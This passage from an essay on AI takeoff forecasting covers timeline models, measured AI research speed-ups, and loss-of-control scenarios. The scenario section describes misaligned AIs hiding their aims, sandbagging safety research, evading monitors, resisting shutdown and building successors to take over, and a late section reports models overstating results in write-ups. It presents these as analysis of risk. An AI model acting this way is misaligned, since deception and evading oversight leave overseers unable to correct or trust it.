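Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

Other values that the authors discuss give quite different answers:

| Present uplift | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Uplift at AC | Time until AC |
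|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months, their corrected figure from staff surveys at Anthropic | 20 | 15 months |
| 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
| 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32, the full model's median | 25 months |

The calculation is easy to follow and dispute, which makes it more useful than a guess about infinite time horizons. But it covers only the start of the takeoff. A 20-fold uplift in coding doesn't make AI research 20 times faster, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run.

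The authors also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each author then combined the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods with weights of his own and adjusted the result by judgement. Their forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown:

| Arrival of AC, August 2026 forecasts | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
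|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo was struck that all the methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because he chose the inputs for every method. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that favored the views they already held, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

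### Training runs, floors and caps

Before the August revision, software improvements in the takeoff simulation immediately improved the AI doing the research. The revised simulation includes the training runs that many improvements need before they take effect. During a run, the old AI continues the research, and improvements accumulate until the next AI is ready.

This adds a delay to every round of the loop, much as Ord's generation time does. A delay of a few months barely affects slow takeoffs, but it rules out many of the fastest ones. The average simulated takeoff became somewhat longer with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs. Both men then used their own judgement to shorten the result, Lifland because the model still omits automated chip production.

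Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, adjusted the model's longest and shortest takeoffs, measured from AC to TED-AI. He thought AI would speed up chip design and manufacturing, making takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, so he randomly assigned each simulation a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability. He also suspected that real research has sequential steps that no model includes, and noted that the group had only just remembered to include retraining. He therefore gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum.

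These rules shorten three-quarters of the simulated takeoffs longer than ten years, because a takeoff that long keeps its length only if the draw is "no limit". They reduce half of those longer than five years to five years or less, and a quarter of those longer than two years to two. They lengthen a quarter of the takeoffs shorter than six months to six months. Halstead also reweighted the simulations to match his own forecast for AC, which changes the final distribution of takeoff lengths.

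The resulting distribution has more of its weight between six months and five years. However, the floor and the caps reflect Halstead's judgement, so they aren't independent evidence for an intermediate-speed takeoff. His reason for the floor is better supported than his reason for the caps, because the group had found one missing delay and had no reason to think it was the last.

### METR's simpler model

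METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, uses a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Thomas Kwa, who built the simpler model in about 15 hours, objected that the larger one was far too sensitive to assumptions about the time horizon. Changing how much shorter each successive doubling of the time horizon gets could move the arrival of AC from 2028 to 2049.

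Kwa dropped the time horizon altogether. Leaving out a constant, software efficiency *S* grows as

*dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)*

*L* is human research labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, which gives the same factor of *1 / (1 − f)* as in Davidson's model. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β again measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve that rises with the logarithm of effective compute, *C* × *S*, and never quite reaches 100%.

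Kwa chose several cautious assumptions: AI never does all the research, more work on one task can't make up for less on another, and superhuman research taste gives no separate boost. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032. In most simulations, by 2035 software is at least a thousand times more efficient than today's, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high.

Most of that output comes from growth in computing power. At 99% automation, people can put 100 times as much labour into each remaining task, but the resulting speed-up is 100^α. In Kwa's ranges, α is only about 0.1 to 0.35, which gives a speed-up of between 1.6 and 5 times.

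Kwa presents the model as a forecast of timelines because it leaves out what superhuman research taste might do after full automation. Its inputs still imply how long the transition to nearly full automation would take. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes between 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute, depending on how steep the S-curve is. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the product of Kwa's starting rates for software and chips, this transition takes between 2.7 and 7.5 years. Faster research would shorten it, and a slowdown in chip production would lengthen it.

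The result is useful because it shows that very powerful AI in the early 2030s doesn't depend on infinite time horizons. Kwa wrote that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down. That claim is too strong, since he describes his model's inputs as educated guesses. He also doubted that anyone could test the model on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

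### Grading the scenario

The dated predictions in the AI 2027 scenario can be checked against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) does this for the scenario's quantitative predictions and calculates a pace for each, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. The aggregate was about 65% in February 2026 and about 75% in July, when more data was available. The August update gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged.

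At 65% of the scenario's pace, its one-year takeoff would start later and last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 90%, it would last just over 13 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo warned that growth in training compute and research staff would probably slow, causing further delay unless AI made up the difference.

This use of the grades is questionable. A critic pointed out that in February AI's speed-up of research, which drives the scenario's takeoff, was only 17% of the prediction. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had pulled the average up. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The group also attributes part of the low figure to having lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

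The scenario also wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects and make computing power a national priority by mid-2026. Leading American companies probably fell short of the security level it gave OpenBrain. Public attention to AI had not risen at all in the survey the authors had chosen, and they called this their biggest error. These misses affect how governments might respond to a takeoff more than how fast it would go. Nobody has yet been able to grade the predictions about the takeoff itself.

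### The November 2026 update

Three months after the August forecast, METR estimated from an investigation at Anthropic that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

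All the forecasters now expect SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new figures also imply a short takeoff in many cases, because TED-AI would have to follow SAR within a year for both to arrive in 2027.

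Lifland and colleagues checked the start date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in research taste gives SAR in July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027. Engineers' reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when limited to simulations that match METR's estimate. That date is the least convincing because it comes from a few runs of a model that had just failed. The researchers looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusion.

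In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and noted that small differences in acceleration can greatly change the date.

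In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson found that the evidence strongly favours an earlier start, since AI is already speeding up research more than he had expected, but gives only moderate support for an explosion afterwards. Many readers had treated these as one question. To assess whether an explosion would follow, he traced how more capable AI adds research labour, how that labour adds to total research effort, and how that effort leads to more capable AI.

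Davidson greatly raised his estimate of the strength of the link from capability to labour, because a moderate rise in capability had added a lot of useful labour. He raised his estimate for the link from effort to capability only a little, and his estimate for the link from labour to total effort also changed little. Research had roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most severe bottlenecks. A milder bottleneck could still appear at a tenfold speed-up, and it would lengthen the takeoff without changing when it starts.

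## Loss-of-control scenarios set over months to years

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. A forecast of faster AI research doesn't show how this would happen. Early accounts described it happening suddenly, and later ones spread it over months or years. For safety, the most important period in any of these scenarios is the time between the first visible evidence of trouble and the point where people can't undo it. This window for correction can be much shorter than the takeoff.

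### The sudden version

An AI is *misaligned* if its aims differ from the ones its developers intended. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both argued that a capable misaligned AI would have a reason to hide the difference for as long as people could switch it off. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its own aims once nobody can stop it. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of good aims, since a misaligned AI that is hiding its aims would also behave well. Yudkowsky concluded that people could not learn from this failure and try again, as engineers usually do, because it would leave them unable to.

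In the very fast, local takeoff that Yudkowsky defended in 2008, one system gains power within hours or days. If that system also hides its aims, outsiders see nothing unusual beforehand, and only corrections made before the takeoff are useful. But concealment doesn't require a fast takeoff, since an AI could hide its aims for years if nobody caught it. Most of the later scenarios keep the concealment but slow down the rest of the takeoff.

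### Losing influence by degrees

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) thought the sudden version was probably wrong and offered a two-part story instead. The first part doesn't require AI systems to have hidden aims. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. As AI takes over more decisions, companies, police forces and legislatures get better at producing good figures, but the figures become a worse guide to actual conditions.

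People can correct this for a while by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people also delegate the corrections to AI that pursues measurable goals. Many people sense that something is wrong, but they are also getting richer, and experts disagree about whether things are going badly. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that people had lost control.

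The second part does involve hidden aims. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence has a good reason to perform well. Such systems would at first make themselves useful, but now and then one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might run off with its investors' money, or an automated police system might resist being shut down. These failures would be warnings, but a thorough response to them could be expensive. Christiano also noted that if people deal well with every small failure, they may never get a medium-sized one that persuades them to do more.

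The scenario ends in a "correlated automation failure". Society now depends on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if a large share of them stopped cooperating at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few to fail, which makes the shock worse and causes more to fail. Influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to behave well. This could happen without a visible disaster. For example, military leaders might give an order that is not carried out.

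A commenter on the essay doubted this step, because the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would have reason to police one another. Another replied with the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders became warlords without a strong agreement among themselves. The example shows that a mass defection doesn't need a conspiracy, but it is less useful for judging how likely one is among AI systems. That probably depends on how similar the systems are. Thousands of copies of one model seem more likely to defect at the same time than products from twenty companies.

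Christiano gave no schedule in the essay, though he wrote that he would be scared even with several years to prepare. In replies to comments, he said he expected AI that could cause a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before a very rapid acceleration in technology, and guessed that about a year might separate the loss of human steering from a takeover by force. The gradual part could therefore look brief to an onlooker. He described it at length because he thought it contained the last moments when people could still change the outcome. He also thought the most likely outcome was that people would avoid catastrophe altogether.

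In a 2021 AXRP interview, he explained why the window closes even if people eventually notice. Once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could stop them from taking it back. If AIs count as "people", nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose the change.

### Whether a few months' lead is enough

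Christiano's story takes place across a whole society, but in August 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a single project could become able to take over the world even if AI progress followed Christiano's picture of a much faster Industrial Revolution. He worried that a misaligned AI inside the leading project might use that ability.

He argued that during the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could probably have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress were ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage, and companies today often lead their rivals by that much. In his scenario, outsiders would see rapid progress and notice the leading companies becoming more secretive about their research. Leaks, spies or an alliance of rivals might close the gap, but the Soviet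 Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to take over the world.) Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 a year. The rival is three years behind. If both begin to work ten times faster, the rival can find those 300 ideas in less than four months. Faster progress therefore shortens both the lead a project needs and the lead it has.

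How long a leading project keeps its lead depends on secrecy. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the lead stays the same length in time, because an otherwise identical rival makes the same progress at the same pace, only later. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the lead shrinks quickly, because rivals can use that research too. A lead of months is therefore much easier to keep in a takeoff that happens inside a few secretive companies than in one that spreads through an open industry.

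Kokotajlo still accepted part of the argument. He thought that a lead of four months to three years would be decisive if a project could keep it, and that one company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. He also pointed out that a company could gain control of a government through lobbying and activism instead of war, perhaps after AIs had gained control of the company. By 2021 he considered a version of Christiano's breakdown the most plausible route to disaster, and he had become more interested in when people would pass the point of no return than in who could conquer the world.

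### How ordinary training could produce the problem

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, tried to show that no exotic mistake is necessary. She imagined a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks. People and automatic measures score Alex's work, and training pushes it towards higher scores. She made three assumptions:

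- Magma keeps building more powerful models and doesn't pause before they could defeat humanity.
- This style of training, applied to larger models and harder tasks, is enough to produce an AI that can advance science by itself.
- Magma works hard on everyday safety but takes only basic precautions against a takeover.

If all three hold, Cotra considered a takeover more likely than not. She argued that because people make mistakes when they score work, an AI that understands its evaluators can sometimes score higher by telling them what they want to hear than by being honest. Training therefore rewards Alex for looking safe, whatever its aims are, and Alex passes Magma's tests.

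Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of its AI to work on research. They produce decades' worth of innovation in months and make the world almost unrecognisable within a few years. Cotra compared Magma's staff to someone from 1700 watching a speeded-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The staff can no longer judge individual decisions, so they score the copies on rough measures such as profits. At some point the copies could get higher scores by taking control of the scoring than by continuing to earn them. Cotra thought that an AI with aims other than a high score would also want to be free of human control by then.

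If people caught an early attempt, the easiest response would be to penalise it in training, but Cotra expected this to teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity. The evidence could also stay ambiguous. If Magma corrected each bad behaviour and found fewer new ones over time, researchers would disagree about whether its methods were working or the model had learned which behaviours the tests detect. Cotra warned that by the time the evidence was beyond dispute, a takeover attempt might be only months away.

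Cotra assumed the short duration of this scenario rather than deriving it. She expected slower progress, with many specialised models that improve over years of use, but chose a sharper takeoff because it was easier to explain. She thought the main argument would carry over to the slower case. That seems right for the claim that training rewards the appearance of safety, but less so for the loss of oversight, since the staff in her scenario lose track mainly because so much happens in a few months.

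### The misaligned ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues combined a flawed training process of this kind with a race between companies and countries. In their scenario, a company called OpenBrain trains its AI, Agent-4, mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. Only a small part of the training concerns honesty, and it works only when somebody can check the answers. Agent-4 ends up caring about research progress and its own influence, and hardly at all about what people want.

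In the scenario, tests in September 2027 suggest that Agent-4 has been holding back on safety research, and monitoring tools flag signs that it is thinking about deception. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, since the tools also raise false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and return to its weaker predecessor. OpenBrain's managers hesitate because DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. By then, OpenBrain makes about eight years' worth of ordinary progress in algorithms every two months.

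In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House puts officials on a joint committee with OpenBrain. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not their cause.

The rest of this ending takes more than two years. As Lifland summarised it in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Agent-4 builds a successor that serves its aims, and the company and then the government come to rely on the successor. AIs direct the construction of robots and factories in 2028 and 2029. The United States and China agree to replace their rival systems with a shared one, unaware that both countries' AIs are misaligned, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone.

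Filan asked why an AI far more capable than people would wait two years. Lifland, who put the point of no return at the end of 2027, answered that the AI has little to lose by waiting. It uses the extra time to build power plants, chip factories and robots, until it is extremely confident that it could survive without human workers. After 2027, the pace therefore depends on physical construction rather than research. Lifland admitted that he and his co-authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing. He also found it somewhat odd that the AI would be sure of its control over people but unsure that it could manage without them.

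Few signs of trouble appear during those years because the AI never tries to escape. Lifland explained that the leading companies hold most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped AI would probably fall behind the ones that stayed, and people would unite against it if they noticed. An AI that stays can gain influence just by giving managers and officials useful advice.

In this scenario, more than two years pass between the first evidence and the takeover, but people can use only about four months of them. The public has less than three months because it learns of the problem from the leak. Anyone who hears that the takeover comes in 2030 could easily imagine a much longer warning.

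| Scenario | Assumed duration | What people can notice | Corrections still possible | What closes the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover (Yudkowsky, Bostrom) | Hours or days | Nothing unusual | Only those made before takeoff | The AI becomes strong enough to act openly |
| Gradual loss of influence (Christiano) | No fixed length, possibly several years | Good figures and a vague sense that something is wrong | Better measures and new restrictions, for a while | The system becomes too complex for people to correct |
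| Correlated breakdown (Christiano) | A gradual build-up, then a rapid collapse | Occasional serious failures of automated systems | Removing bad systems and depending less on AI | A shock causes more failures than society can recover from |
| Decisive lead (Kokotajlo, 2019, later withdrawn) | A few years, with a lead of four months to three years | Rapid progress and companies that go quiet | Leaks, spying, alliances of rivals | The leader gets too far ahead |
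| Takeover after ordinary training (Cotra) | Months of extreme progress, within a few years of deployment | Good test results and perhaps a failed attempt | Pausing, or changing how the AI learns | People can no longer follow what the AIs are doing |
| Misaligned ending of *AI 2027* | About four months to the point of no return, then over two years to the takeover | Suspicious test results, then a leaked memo | Going back to a weaker AI | The committee votes to continue, and Agent-4 builds its successor |

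### What a slower takeover has to explain

In the sudden version, one system has to deceive its developers until it can act. A slower version also requires that people fail to intervene when they have time to, because they miss the warning signs, misread them, or decide they would lose too much by stopping. Christiano relies on all three reasons, Cotra mostly on misreading, and *AI 2027* mostly on what people would lose by stopping.

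Misaligned AIs may also have to pass on their aims, because an AI that hides its aims gains little if developers replace it within months with a model that doesn't share them. Filan asked why Agent-4 should manage this on its first attempt when people had failed. Lifland replied that Agent-4 could put at least a thousand times as much skilled thinking into the problem as human researchers could, and that copying aims it already has might be easier than instilling new ones. Even so, Agent-4 has to slow down other research to give itself time, and it faces a version of its developers' dilemma because slowing down too much would attract attention. The thousandfold figure is a guess, and passing on its aims is one of the less secure steps in the story.

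Christiano's version avoids the problem because, if training regularly produces systems that seek influence, each generation can acquire the tendency from its own training rather than from earlier systems. But these systems may have different goals, which makes it less certain that they would act together.

Many people find it hard to believe that months of visible trouble would bring no effective response. A response does become more likely the longer the window before the point of no return. If, purely for illustration, people had a 5% chance of successfully intervening each month, the chance would be 19% over four months and 64% over twenty. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that progress in 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in their story, which would turn a four-month window into one of twenty months or of less than four weeks. The speed of research could therefore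 decide whether a legislature has time to act. The calculation is too optimistic for Christiano's scenario, where the monthly chance falls as people come to depend more on AI.

*AI 2027* addresses the objection by including a large public reaction and a close vote. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, and the scenario's other ending begins from the same meeting. In that ending, the company slows down and people keep control, but the company has only a few months to spare and can't be sure its new methods worked. Lifland said the team had also tried to write a good ending in which solving the problem took longer than two or three months, but they struggled to find one that seemed realistic because it needed too much cooperation between rival countries.

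Another reply to the objection is that outsiders may not see the early months of a takeoff. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its best models for research long before it releases anything comparable. It has promised to show new models to British government testers before deployment, but it defines deployment to exclude internal use. By the time the memo leaks, Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily work. With this kind of secrecy, the public could get only a few weeks' warning of a year-long takeoff. But secrecy explains a late public response better than a weak one, since the people who voted to continue had seen the evidence.

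*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but Lifland now expects a smaller lead. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American competitors are only one month behind at the start of 2027. Lifland thought close competition would narrow the gap between what companies have and what the public can see, and rival AIs might help detect a misaligned one. But a company with a rival one month behind has even less time to pause, and several misaligned AIs might cooperate. Lifland was unsure whether the benefits or the dangers would matter more. He also suspected that one company could still pull ahead late in a fast takeoff, especially if the government came to trust that company's AI most.

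## What measured AI progress says about the tempo

People who disagree about how long a takeoff would last also disagree about what would come before it. Yudkowsky expected no clear warning, because world output would stay on trend and an AI too weak to escape its operators might do nothing unusual. The AI Futures Project expects research inside a few AI companies to speed up for months or years before superintelligence, while outsiders see little except the products. Christiano expected the world economy to change first, with growth averaging 19% a year for four years.

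The last two predictions can be compared with data, mostly from AI companies. Yudkowsky's is harder to check because he allowed for some years of human-led progress before the sudden takeoff.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before it launched its coding agent in February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite a second series, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers research and development as a whole. AI completed 1% of this work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

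OpenAI instead compares the hours its agents run with the hours its researchers work. Until June 2026, the agents' total was lower. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). The company believes it now has an automated research "intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what the agents write, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

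None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up the work. If AI writes 80% of a company's code, the company might be producing five times as much code as before, with its engineers writing as much as ever, or the same amount, with its engineers writing a fifth as much. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

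In a July note, METR (2026) estimated how much more productive researchers would be if they produced eight times as much code. Even if AI helps more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, the implied uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7. METR then gave reasons to distrust that result. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. It may also speed people up more than twentyfold on code that nobody would have written before and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. *My picture of the present in AI* adds that AI-written code is often sloppier and that sometimes nobody understands how it fits into the larger system, though for much AI research this isn't catastrophic.

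Even if the 26% is all work that people used to do, and they moved at once to the remaining 74%, the formula *1 / (1 − f)* from Davidson's model gives a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The gain is smaller if part of the 26% is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with AI was of this kind.

### How much faster people work

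METR tried to measure the speed-up directly by randomly choosing which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI on. In its first experiment, in 2025, the developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up, the measured speed-up was roughly 4% to 20%.

METR (2026) thinks the second result is probably too low. By then developers expected so much from AI that some stayed out of the study, and some who took part withheld the tasks they most wanted AI to help with. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers. The most active users of AI were the most likely to be missing. As AI improves, the results matter more, but this problem also gets worse and makes experiments of this design less informative.

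Staff surveys give much larger numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR doubts that such surveys mean much. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that relied on an earlier staff survey. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and to the fact that people generally can't judge their own speed-up. In its own survey in May, METR (2026) asked separately about the time that AI saves and the value of what people get done, which can differ greatly. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's AI made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of error,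 and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That is an enormous speed-up measured by time, but Anthropic would never have spent four years on the fixes, so they were worth less to it than four years of work.

### From faster people to faster models

The most direct evidence on the pace of AI progress is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. METR's public evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).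 Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

Epoch AI's public index allows a rough check. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model in November 2025, scored 154, with an interval of about 151.5 to 158.4. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The frontier therefore rose 20 points in a year, about 1.4 times the trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Allowing only for the uncertainty in the earlier score, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.6.

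Progress had sped up once before. The best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. It attributes the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI was doing very little AI research at the time. An ordinary new idea can therefore speed up progress, and a doubling of the pace is weak evidence of a feedback loop unless other evidence links it to AI's own work. METR tentatively credits AI with most of the present acceleration, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

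If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra explains why in three steps.

1. Software supplies only part of the growth in effective compute. If its share is *s* and computing power grows as before, software has to improve *1 + 1/s* times as fast to double the total. That is 3 times if *s* is a half, and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds.
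2. Software research needs labour and experiments. If labour has a weight *w* and the computing power for experiments doesn't change, labour has to speed up by *(1 + 1/s)^(1/w)*. Cotra gives the two inputs equal weight, so she squares the figure from the first step. Using a range of 2 to 3 for that step, she gets 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that it has to be about tenfold.

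Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the current speed-up at about twelvefold, which she finds surprisingly close. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends so much on *w*. This table applies the formula from her second step, before any allowance for harder ideas:

| Weight of labour in research | Speed-up needed if software is half of progress | If software is two-thirds |
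|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 5-fold | 4-fold |
| One-half | 9-fold | 6-fold |
| One-third | 27-fold | 16-fold |

The same uncertainty probably lies behind an argument from the spring. Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take about a fortyfold uplift, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its guess is that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and that the AI Futures Project's model would require about eightfold. Anthropic's figure would follow from a labour weight of slightly under a third, close to the one Ho and Whitfill used. Neither side was unreasonable, but unless Anthropic's researchers work 40 times faster, METR's later result favours the lower estimates.

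Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt covered the findings in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The laboratory's capability index had climbed steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment in its organisation. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

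These statements may conflict less than they seem to. If AI doubled the speed of DeepMind's researchers, and labour and software each had a weight of one-half, overall progress would be only about 20% faster, which could easily go unnoticed in a steady-looking index. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant that AI now does a lot of the work, which can be true even if the company's pace hasn't changed. The October figures deserve more weight as evidence about the tempo than a remark in an interview, and they suggest that the acceleration at Anthropic may not be general.

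AI's effect on the pace of research was easy to underestimate, even at Anthropic. The company's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR, using the private version of the same document, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Forecasters underestimated the speedup too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

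This fits the prediction of gradual acceleration inside laboratories better than the other two predictions. It also means that any crossing of the threshold showed up as a disagreement over the second decimal place.

### Whether AI can invent new methods

Most of the measured gains come from tasks with a clear answer. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested two models on a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

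Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. A company that relied on such reports to guide its research would lose some of the time AI had saved. Two newer models did better but fell short of a full solution. They already had information about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

Anthropic has published more encouraging results. In April 2026 it gave a team of agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

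Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model of November 2025 suggested something better than the researchers' choice in 51% of cases, and its best model of April 2026 did so in 64%. This suggests that the models' judgement is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic had picked only moments when the researchers chose badly.

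AI now seems very good at improving a score that somebody else has defined, and much worse at finding new ideas worth testing. In the AI Futures Model, this second skill, called research taste, determines how long it takes to get from automated coding to fully automated research. If research taste keeps lagging, that stage could last a year or more, but one method and two models are too little evidence to tell whether it will.

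### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that the loop needs a 15% gain in research productivity per index point to sustain itself, and that the actual gain has been at most about 9%. At 14 points a year, a 15% gain per point would multiply productivity about sevenfold in a year, while a 9% gain would multiply it by a little over three. Chan and colleagues conclude from this that AI research has not yet reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably bringing it close.

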